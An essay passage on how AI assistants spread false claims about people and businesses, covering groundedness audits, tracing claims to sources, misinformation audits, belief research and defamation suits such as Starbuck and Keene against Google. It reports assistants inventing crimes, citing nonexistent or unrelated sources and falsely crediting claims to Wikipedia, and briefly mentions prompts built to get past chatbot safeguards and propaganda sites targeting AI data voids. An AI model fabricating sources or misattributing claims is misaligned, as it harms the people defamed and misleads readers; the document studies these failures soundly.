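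When an assistant cites its sources, researchers can measure groundedness, which is how well those sources support the answer's statements. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that would also work on the bakery claim. Suppose the assistant answers: "The bakery is closed. Health inspectors shut it in March because of rats. A local blog reported that neighbours had complained for months." It cites only the blog post, which gives no date.

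1. A language model splits the answer into single claims: the bakery is closed, inspectors closed it, they did so in March, the reason was rats, and a blog reported complaints.
2. The model labels each claim. Vykopal and colleagues added a label for reported claims, which attribute information to someone else, and left these out of the score. The neighbours' complaints drop out here.
3. The model rewrites the four remaining claims so that each makes sense alone, with the bakery's name in place of "it".
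4. Software cuts the cited pages into pieces of 500 characters and picks the five that best match each claim.
5. A judge, also a language model, reads those pieces and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
6. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number judged.

The blog post supports three of the four claims, so the answer scores 75%. The harmless claim about March fails. The other three, which could ruin the baker, pass because the check compares the answer with the blog post and not with the inspectors' register. The check is a poor test of truth, but it identifies what the assistant added to its source.

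Vykopal and colleagues used 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They wrote six prompts for each claim, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from one who believed it. In the second half of 2025, they entered the prompts into the public web versions of four assistants with search on. They also sorted the cited sites by credibility, mostly using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 sites. The table gives the percentage of claims that the cited pages supported.

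| Assistant | Any cited page | A credible page | A credible page, local issues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 77 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 75 | 64 |
| Perplexity | 86 | 81 | 67 |
| Qwen Chat | 74 | 72 | 53 |

Between 14% and 26% of the claims had no support in any cited page, and this share was almost the same whether the user sounded sceptical or convinced. Sites with poor ratings supported at most 1.4% of any assistant's claims, but those claims were concentrated in certain answers. When Qwen Chat cited such a site, about 60% of the factual claims in that answer rested on poorly rated sites. A bakery blogger would probably have no rating, so the rat story would count as grounded, but the method could not classify its source as good or bad.

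All four assistants have changed since then, and newer audits report somewhat better results. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who judged that about 11% of 98,020 claims had insufficient support. The two studies used different questions and tested different products, so the lower rate may not reflect an improvement.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, shows how much such percentages leave out. The researchers identified 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175. The rest either had no citation, or had some cited pages that the researchers could not recover and no support in the ones they could. One overview that failed the check told a user to keep a child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. In a sample, human coders disagreed with the judge model in 19 cases,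 and in 16 of those they found support that the model had missed. A court that relied on such an automated check would sometimes mistake a repeated falsehood for an invented one.

### Why a failed check does not prove invention

An assistant may read a page and not cite it. Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 real conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including records of what each search returned. They traced a fair number of claims to pages that the search had found but the answer did not cite. Someone who checked the answer only against its links would have mistaken those claims for inventions. Other unsupported claims probably came from the model's memory, and these were often wrong.

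Pages also disappear. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Allaham and Diakopoulos could not collect the text of 27.1% of the web addresses in their study, because the pages were inaccessible, gone, or not text. If the blogger deletes the post about the rats, the baker may have no way to show that it existed. Of the 19,154 pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos could read and classify, a detector labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but another AI system will have invented some of the claims that an assistant accurately repeats.

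A passed check doesn't prove repetition either. The assistant might have guessed "rats" on its own and then linked to the blog because the page fitted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that writes from retrieved text and found that whether it cites a passage is separate from whether it took the statement from that passage.

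The better test is to ask the same question again without the blog post in the model's input. If the answer no longer mentions the rats, the post was the source. Only the provider can do this properly, because nobody else knows exactly which pages the model received.

Some AI answers fall between repeating a falsehood and inventing one. Grybniak's suits against Google and X concern real documents that the AI allegedly overstated. The SEC had accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling crypto tokens without registering them. A federal court ruled for the SEC on registration but found that the facts on fraud were in genuine dispute. Grybniak then settled without admitting anything. One AI answer nevertheless stated that a federal court had ruled that Grybniak committed securities fraud. Writing in Reason, Volokh contrasts these suits with earlier ones over hallucinations or the merging of documents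 about people with similar names. He notes that complaints about overstatement are common in ordinary libel cases against newspapers.

A groundedness check could classify the sentence about Grybniak only by splitting it into small claims. The SEC did accuse him of fraud, and a court did find a violation of securities law, but no court found fraud. As a single claim, the sentence is false and unsupported, yet most of its parts have a source. The unsourced part causes the damage, so a court can infer rather little about how much the company's software contributed to the harm from the proportion of an answer that is repetition.

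### Claims that come from training

If the assistant did not search, there is no source page to check, but the claim may still be a repetition. *TruthfulQA* (2021) could not trace any particular misconception to its source, so it argued indirectly that models were imitating their training text. As the paper had predicted, larger models generally gave more false answers. When a few words were changed to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Difficulty with the form of the questions would not explain that pattern. This is decent evidence that imitation explained many of the false answers overall, though it can't show that a given answer was a copy.

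Kalai and colleagues' 2025 theory of guessing covers falsehoods that nobody wrote. Guesses tend to vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person. Anyone can therefore run a crude test by asking an assistant the same question fifty times with web search switched off. If its answers vary between a fire, a burst pipe and a family quarrel, it is almost certainly inventing them. If it answers "rats" nearly every time, something in its training favours that answer. In *Walters*, Riehl and Walters entered the same words the next day and could not get the embezzlement story again, which is consistent with a guess.

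But an answer can be stable without having a source. If most of the bakery closures in the training text involved rats, a model might consistently give rats as the reason a particular bakery closed, even if nobody had ever accused that bakery of having them. The test is also weak evidence about an answer from several months ago, because the provider may have changed the model since.

Computer scientists have tried to trace outputs to training documents more directly. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of method. The simplest looks for training passages that resemble the output, but resemblance doesn't show that a passage caused the output. A fact-check that quoted the rat story to refute it would match, just as the blog post would.

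Influence functions come closer to identifying a cause by estimating how much the model's probability of writing a sentence would change if one document had counted slightly more or less in training. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a document's contribution over every possible combination of the other documents. Even 30 documents have more than a billion combinations, so researchers can only approximate the value for a web-sized collection. The estimated effect of a blog post with 200 readers would normally be tiny, and the approximation error could easily be larger.

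Wührl and colleagues consider the problem largely unsolved, and add that any solution would need access to the training data, which commercial services do not disclose. Some non-profit projects publish all their training data, and other researchers have built tools for searching collections of that size. An outsider can at least search a project's data to check whether anyone had written that the bakery had rats. If nobody had, the model invented the claim. If somebody had, the model may have repeated it or made a guess that happened to match. A commercial provider could run the same search on its own data without publishing it, and could then admit some inventions but rarely prove a repetition.

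### "According to Wikipedia"

An AI assistant can also mislead people about where its claim came from, as James Keene alleges Google's did in a lawsuit in federal court in Illinois. Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story the television series *Black Bird* dramatised. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that in late May 2025 an AI Overview stated that he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". The complaint says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. A later overview allegedly added that the sentence was for murdering three women.

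In the series, Keene befriends a suspected serial killer in prison to get a confession out of him. Google's software plausibly drew on a text about both men and gave the other man's sentence to Keene. If so, the claim combines true facts about different people and adds a false reference. It is still an invention, since nobody had made the claim about Keene, but the reference makes it look like a repetition. A reader who doubted the AI might believe the claim without checking it, because it is credited to an encyclopaedia that thousands of people edit. The false reference also wrongs Wikipedia's editors by blaming them for a libel they didn't write.

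In this case, either side should easily be able to check whether the software repeated the claim or invented it, because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, including what the page contained in May 2025. The dispute has mostly been about issues that don't depend on the answer. Google relied on its disclaimers and called its overviews starting points for research. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed because the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, which is a question of fact that a judge does not settle at that early stage. The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice.

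In an amended complaint filed on 14 October 2026, Keene alleges that the life sentence reappeared in an overview in June 2026, this time with a location, Butner in North Carolina. Overviews in July and September allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and one stated that he had received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced a weapons charge or was a kingpin. These later statements look more like Grybniak's problem than like the false life sentence, because they seem to exaggerate a real record. The same product can evidently produce both kinds of falsehood about one person within a few months, and a court would have to sort them statement by statement.

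False attribution is common enough that a citation is weak evidence of repetition. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers and trial records that three models had given in answers to biomedical questions. Only 37% of the cited works fully supported the claim beside them, 47% partly supported it, and 16% were the wrong work, although a second judge model put that last share at 11%. Citing the wrong work had no detectable link with whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, so a wrong reference doesn't show that the model invented the claim. The model may have learned a fact correctly and then cited the wrong source for it.

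Some references point to sources that don't exist. One of the three models, GLM-5.1, made up identifiers, mostly for clinical trials, and ABA Journal reports that Starbuck alleges in his suit that Google's AI cited sources that were "complete fabrications". In the Munich case the cited pages existed, but none made the claim about the publisher. A reader who clicks will usually discover a fabricated source faster than an unrelated real page, because noticing a dead link takes less time than making sure a long article never mentions something.

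### Who should have to show where a claim came from

Sometimes nobody can establish where a false claim came from, and one side then has to lose the argument by default. Keene's complaint quotes Google as privately apologising for "an unknown error", which suggests that even the company did not know.

In civil cases, claimants usually have to prove their claim and defendants their excuses. The bakery has to show that the assistant published a damaging statement about it, but not who came up with the statement, because that is not part of defamation. The statement's origin matters when the provider argues that it only passed on what someone else wrote. Section 230 works as a defence and applies only to information from another party, and a newspaper that relies on the wire-service defence has to point to the agency's story. On ordinary principles, then, the provider should have to produce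 the source.

The provider's better access to evidence is also a reason to place the burden of explanation on it. The provider has, or could keep, a record of the search, the pages returned and the version of the model that wrote the answer, and it can rerun the question with the blog removed. The baker has only a screenshot. Judges have long shifted the burden in situations like this. In *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a dealer's window onto a man in the street who could not explain how it had happened. The court held that the dealer had to explain it because he controlled the barrels.

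Users can sometimes get part of the record. Amani and colleagues built their collection from data that users had requested under European privacy law and then donated, and it included the search results behind each answer. But the record belongs to the customer who asked about the bakery, so the baker would have to find that customer and ask for it.

The strongest objection is that a provider can keep records of its searches but, with current methods, can't trace most of what its model learned in training. It would therefore be treated as the inventor of claims that its model had only repeated. This is unfair, but only to a limited extent. The provider would lose only the excuse that somebody else had made the claim first, and the baker would still have to prove fault where the law requires it. The excuse also matters much less when the provider can't name an author, because the bakery then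 has nobody else to pursue, just as if the model had made the story up.

Another worry is that companies would respond by attaching a link to every sentence. That would help them only if courts accepted a link as proof, and the evidence on false attribution is a good reason not to. The provider should have to show that the page contained the accusation when the assistant read it, and that the assistant did not make it worse. Keeping such records for every answer would be expensive and would store a lot of information about what people ask. Keeping them only for a fixed period, as Lidsky and Daves suggest for search records, would reduce both problems, but a baker who heard about the rats a year later might find the record gone.

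The presumption is better suited to ordering corrections and compensation than to assigning blame. Publicly accusing a company's product of fabrication is serious, and a critic who does so should have more evidence than the company's failure to find a source. Punitive damages should also require more evidence, because courts award them for bad conduct rather than missing records.

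## How much reach and belief does repetition by an AI add?

Even if a provider's records prove that its assistant took the rat story from the blog, they don't show how much damage the answer did. The earlier estimate of how many believers the answer added used made-up numbers. Researchers have real figures for parts of that calculation, though usually not for the same falsehood.

### How often assistants repeat false claims

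NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, runs the best-known audits. Its researchers pick ten false claims that are spreading online and put them to about ten leading chatbots. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes three styles of prompt. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt takes it for granted, and a malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. In August 2025, the researchers asked the chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, a story from a Russian influence operation.

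The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind in four audits. The figures for the two August audits come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), those for June from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), and those for July from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For the August audits, the last column is 100% minus the other two.

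| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 28.5 | 11.5 | 60 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

NewsGuard stressed that the rate of repetition had nearly doubled in a year. But in August 2024 the chatbots declined almost a third of the prompts and repeated the claim in about 26% of the answers they did give, so the rise among answers was from 26% to 35%. Debunking also became more common. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise in false answers to AI companies letting chatbots answer more prompts and giving them access to the web that year. On the harm-added view, a refusal adds no believers and a debunk may remove some, so the doubling alone doesn't show that chatbots were misleading twice as many people.

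The monthly figures also swing too much to show a trend. Talbot and Olson's audit covered 330 answers, 33 for each false claim. The fall from June to July amounts to about 28 answers, so a single claim that most chatbots rejected as false could account for it. According to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time that month, about the same rate as the previous June.

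The rate of repeating false claims varies more between chatbots than between months. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Anthropic's Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Google's Gemini 17%, while Perplexity repeated almost half, after debunking every claim it was given a year earlier. Each chatbot seems to have answered only about 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% would be about three answers.

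In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated claims from the pro-Russian Pravda network in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also said it had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had grouped answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it. Someone who writes a malicious prompt knows what answer they want, so a chatbot that complies may help them mislead others, but it has not misled them.

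Alyukov and colleagues then ran their own test. On 22 April 2025 they entered 13 prompts into the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times each from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Gemini did so most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Only 34 answers cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which treated a propaganda site as an ordinary news source without endorsing the claim.

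None of the 34 citations came from the three prompts about claims that well-known media had widely debunked. The citations came from NewsGuard's prompts and from very specific ones about details that only Pravda sites had reported. Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence of gaps in coverage, or "data voids", rather than successful grooming, which should have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of questions.

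This is reasonable but not conclusive, as they recognise, because someone could target the voids on purpose, though the reader would get the same false answer either way. Lawfare argues that some failures result from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states target the voids.

Chatbots have become more consistent. Alyukov and colleagues cite the audit StopFake described, of three older chatbots from 2023, in which up to 53% of a chatbot's answers conflicted with its other answers to the same prompt. In their own test, the figure was 3–4% for three chatbots and 17% for Gemini. Consistency matters for reach because a chatbot that gives every user the same false answer misleads far more people than one that errs at random.

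These audits lack a baseline. On the harm-added view, the baseline is what people would have read without an AI, which for most people is a page of search results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Every chatbot corrected the false premise in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled.

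The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the stories. They failed to challenge a story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), even though NPR used a lenient test for them. A page of results passed if at least one relevant link did not uncritically repeat the falsehood, even if a user might have clicked on another. One of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the failure rate. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the time. People often see these summaries without having chosen to consult an AI.

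For this type of falsehood, then, a person who asks a chatbot instead of a search engine may be less likely to be misled, so the chatbot may reduce harm. The bakery is in a worse position, because professional fact-checkers don't usually investigate rumours about bakeries. Abu-Fadel describes work by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others on false stories with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had examined and 76% of the rest.

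Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and did not represent normal use. The same objection applies to most audits, because they deliberately ask about falsehoods. Full Fact tested ordinary questions instead. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. The first report covers 22 of them, from simple facts to asylum support. None of the models repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic topics. They more often gave outdated figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

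An outdated figure is hard to classify as either a repeated or an invented falsehood. The assistant took the figure from a source that was right when it was written, but made the claim false by presenting it as current.

Estimating how many people an assistant misleads requires multiplying its failure rate by the number of real questions that touch on a false claim, which outsiders don't know. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, and that about half of those users say they have seen information there that they thought was inaccurate. Those reports leave out any falsehoods the users believed. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish aggregated data on what people ask, which would help more than another audit.

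### What a second encounter does to belief

Some customers will have heard about the rats from a neighbour before the assistant mentions them. People tend to judge a statement truer if they have met it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it for almost fifty years. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements that they are unlikely to know the truth about, then rate the truth of a longer list that mixes the old statements with new ones. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

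*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for suspiciously large effects in small studies, repeated statements scored 0.37 standard deviations higher for perceived truth than new ones. The average repeated statement would therefore score above roughly 64% of new ones. For news headlines, which resemble the rat story more than trivia does, the effect was only 0.17.

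A difference of this size looks smaller on the scale that participants used. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) showed 296 Americans false trivia and conspiracy theories that an earlier group had found equally plausible. Participants rated the statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Seeing a statement once before raised its average rating only slightly, from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia and from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories.

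The effect can last and build up. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, then after a day, a week and a month. Repeated statements still seemed truer than new ones after a month, though the difference was smaller. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia up to 27 times and found that each repetition increased perceived truth by less than the one before. The largest increase came at the second encounter, which is what an assistant provides when it mentions the rats to someone who has heard about them once.

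Paraphrasing does not seem to weaken the effect. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between statements repeated word for word and statements repeated in other words, and the few studies of rewording showed a somewhat larger effect. So whether an assistant changed the blogger's wording may matter in court, but it has little bearing on what the customer ends up believing.

Familiarity gives a repeated falsehood a small advantage over an invented one. The kitchen fire has no such advantage because nobody has heard of it before the assistant mentions it. But the rats story gains only among people who already knew it, and some of them already believed it. The blog has 200 readers and the assistant has perhaps thousands of customers, so most people who hear about the rats from the assistant didn't know the story before. Whether they believe it depends on how far they trust the assistant.

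### Whether people trust an assistant more than a web page

Readers seem to trust the same words slightly less when they think an AI wrote them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 4,927 American adults to read answers to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, but some participants saw it presented as ordinary search results. On average, participants trusted the text less and were less willing to share it when they believed an AI had produced it.

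This average may understate trust among the people who encounter an AI's false claims. Participants who often used generative AI trusted its answers more than those who did not, and frequent users are probably more likely to encounter such claims. The experiment also measured trust in the text of nine answers, mostly on public policy, and not belief in a false claim.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured belief directly. About 300 Americans rated factual claims and opinions on a slider, read an AI's response, and rated them again. The responses varied in detail and confidence. Detailed responses with medium confidence were associated with the largest changes in belief, and the most confident ones reversed fewer opinions. If this holds for false claims, an assistant that writes about the rats in a measured tone and includes details such as a month and a neighbour's complaint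 could be more persuasive than one that flatly insists the story is true.

Longer conversations can change people's beliefs a good deal, in either direction. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) investigated why. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Groups of 127 to 333 people talked to versions of the model with different instructions, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The version told to argue without facts was much less effective, so most of the effect seems to have come from evidence.

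That is encouraging for the answer that cites the inspectors' register, because the register is this sort of evidence. But a reader can't easily tell real evidence from invented evidence. In a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised people's belief in conspiracy theories when told to argue for them about as much as it lowered their belief when told to debunk them. The participants were unsure about the theories beforehand, as most customers would be about the rats. However, the model argued for a position over several turns, whereas the bakery's customer reads a sentence or two.

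### What naming the source or adding a warning changes

In the worked example, adding the words "according to a local blog" halved the number of believers. That figure is an assumption that no experiment supports, but research on the illusory truth effect gives some idea of which additions reduce belief in a false claim.

Ye and colleagues compared studies in which the first encounter included some sign that the statement was false with studies that gave no sign. On average, such signs reversed the effect of repetition, so participants later judged the repeated statement slightly less true than a new one. Corrections after the first encounter reduced the effect of repetition most, by 1.12 standard deviations. Telling people that the source was unreliable reduced it by 0.73, and phrases like "it is unlikely that" by 0.57. Labels, such as a note that fact-checkers disputed the claim, made almost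 no difference. Each estimate rests on between five and 16 measurements, so the ranking could easily change.

Naming the blog differs somewhat from each of these. In the experiments on sources, participants learned that a particular source was wrong, for example that every statement in a woman's voice was false. A customer who reads "according to a local blog" still has to work out how reliable the blog is. How much the attribution helps may also depend on whether the customer still remembers it when judging the claim.

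General warnings did even less. The effect of repetition was 0.34 in studies with a warning beforehand that some statements might be false and 0.44 in studies without one, and the difference disappeared once Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. A permanent line saying that AI can make mistakes resembles those warnings, so the result supports the earlier doubts about disclaimers. However, the participants were rating trivia, not asking for advice.

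Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first saw it worked better, cutting the effect to 0.10, compared with 0.42 for people who did an unrelated task. The benefit seems to fade after about two days. An assistant could ask for a similar judgment by writing "the only source for this is a personal blog; does it seem likely to you?", but most customers would find that irritating.

An AI's expressed doubt can also make a false claim more believable. In a 2024 experiment with 2,159 people, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed participants political headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts on them. ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When it was unsure about a false headline, people became more likely to believe it. Li and Aral found that people trusted an AI's text less when coloured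 highlighting showed how certain the AI was, whether it was confident or not. The two results are compatible, since people can trust an answer less and still take "unsure" to mean "possibly true". An unsure answer about the rats may therefore persuade customers who would otherwise have dismissed the story.

The position of a caveat probably matters too. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It credited the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. The answer mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. Wack told NPR that a reader who has to scroll past several repetitions of disinformation to reach a caveat is not much better off.

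Links are the most common form of attribution in AI answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust in the AI's text, and did so just as much when they were broken or pointed to invented sources. A link to the blog would therefore probably make the customer more confident in the claim about the rats, even if the customer never opened it.

### How far an answer travels

An assistant's answer goes to one person at a time, and only to someone who asked, so its reach is more limited than that of a post that an audience sees without looking for it. AI summaries in search engines reach further because they appear unrequested. Li and Aral ran 11,372 searches in seven countries, and 42% of those in the United States produced an AI answer. Questions produced one much more often than searches for a particular website.

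Those were test searches, drawn from collections that contain many questions, and their rates overstate ordinary exposure. Pew Research Center followed the actual browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, and only 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, although the share has probably changed since.

More importantly, Pew found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in just 1% of visits. Part of the difference between 8% and 15% may come from the searches themselves, because a question with a short answer needs no further reading, but the 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison. If customers asking about the bakery behave the same way, about one in a hundred will open the blog and see how flimsy it is, while the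 rest may take the link itself as reassurance.

Customers can also pass the story on. *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, traced about 126,000 stories examined by fact-checkers that some 3 million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts sped up both kinds equally, so human choices explained the difference.

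Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander narrowed that conclusion in 2021 by reanalysing the data and comparing true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. Most of the differences in speed and pattern disappeared, which suggests that false stories spread by the same process as true ones but catch on more easily. The sample also consists mainly of stories that somebody thought worth checking, so it provides little evidence about ordinary, undisputed news.

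These findings fit the blogger's post better than the assistant's answer. A false story did well on Twitter because people chose to share it, perhaps because it was surprising or disgusting, like a story about rats in a bakery. An assistant doesn't choose what to share in this way and would answer a dull question about opening hours just as readily. Its users may also be less likely to pass the answer on, since Li and Aral's participants were less willing to share text they thought an AI had written. Nobody has traced what happens to false answers outside the chat.

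Resharing can expose people to more political news without detectably persuading them. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users, in an experiment with about 23,000 people over three months around the 2020 US election. The group saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current news. Their political opinions and hostility to the other side did not measurably change.

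An experiment published in *Nature* in 2026 complicates this. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions, but switching it off had no comparable effect. If the algorithm changes people mainly when it is introduced, an experiment that removes it won't detect the change. Neither experiment measured belief in a particular false claim, so neither gives a number for the bakery.

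### Repeated and invented falsehoods side by side

The most useful missing number is how many people asked about the bakery and were given the claim about rats. The provider could count them from its own logs, and a court could order it to disclose the count, as it can order a newspaper to disclose its circulation. It would still be uncertain how many of them believed the claim, but a survey of local people could give a rough estimate. Wolf River's cancelled contracts show that a business can sometimes document its losses directly.

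No study seems to have compared the harm of falsehoods an AI repeated with the harm of those it invented. Audits like NewsGuard's start from claims that are already circulating, so they can't detect inventions. Hallucination tests count errors but don't measure whether anyone believed them. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to read either a rumour that exists online or a similar invented claim, in identical wording, and ask them a week later what they believe.

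On first reading, a repeated claim and an invented one should be about equally convincing, because nothing in the wording shows where a claim came from. The difference could appear when a customer tries to check. In a 2024 *Nature* article, Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that searching online to evaluate false news articles made people more likely to believe them, particularly when the search returned low-quality sources. A customer who searches for the bakery and rats will find the blog, and may count it as a second source although the assistant got the story there, while a search for the kitchen fire will find nothing. In the earlier arithmetic, inventing misled slightly more people than repeating, but the order could be reversed among customers who check.

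## What the provider knew and could correct

Courts and ordinary people judge a reckless provider differently from a careful one, even when their assistants do the same damage, such as driving a thousand customers away from the bakery. They care about fault, so they want to know what the provider knew about the falsehood and what it could reasonably have done to prevent or correct it.

### Negligence and actual malice

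In American defamation law, the fault a claimant must show depends on who the claimant is. A private business such as the bakery usually has to show negligence, meaning that the provider took less care than a reasonable company would have. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If looking up the inspectors' register costs a fraction of a cent and a false report of rats can ruin a shop, a provider that skips the lookup has a weak defense. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let states set their own standard for private claimants, provided they require some fault.

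Public figures have to prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, regardless of spite. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Court described reckless publishers as those who have serious doubts and publish anyway. The evidence must also be clear and convincing, a stricter test than the usual one in civil cases. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that Mark Walters failed under both standards.

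Both standards concern the state of mind or conduct of people, and an assistant's answer usually reaches the customer before any person has seen it. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created the actual malice rule, involved a similar problem. The newspaper had printed an advertisement by supporters of the civil rights movement that contained several errors, and stories in its own files contradicted parts of it. The Court held that having those stories on file did not mean the Times knew the advertisement was wrong. The claimant had to show that the people responsible for publishing it knew, and they had relied on the good reputation of its sponsors.

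An assistant that correctly reports that a bakery is open, then blames a fire when someone asks why it closed, has the right answer stored somewhere in its parameters, but nobody at the company has read it there. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, Volokh argues that the legally relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's.

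Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* lists a further defence argument, that hallucinations do not result from human choice and so can never meet the actual malice standard. This is a good argument about the moment when the software writes the sentence, but it doesn't cover the decisions people make before then, such as which sites the assistant reads, or the decision to leave a falsehood alone after somebody complains. Suppose an editor knows that a reporter has made up crimes about the same man three times, and prints a fourth story about him without checking it. Most people would call the editor reckless, even though the editor doesn't know that the fourth story is false.

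### Starbuck v. Google

An American court has now let a claim of this kind go forward. Robby Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. According to his complaint, he learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was describing him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Bard supplied links to articles, videos and books in support. Starbuck alleges that these sources either did not exist or did not contain what Bard attributed to them.

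He complained the same day in a post on X that tagged Google, its chief executive and its chief scientist. A Google employee who had tested Bard early on contacted him and asked for details by email. In February 2024 he posted again and tagged a senior director, who then began following his account. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help and had just resigned.

The complaint has little detail about the next year and a half. On 31 July and 12 August 2025, Starbuck sent written notices that reached Google's legal department. The 22 statements he is suing over came afterwards, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. In them, Google's AI tools stated, among other things, that:

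- at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct or assault;
- he had been accused of raping a minor;
- he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021;
- he had a 2001 conviction for assault;
- he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment.

Starbuck alleges that all of it is invented, and Google has not contended that any of it is true.

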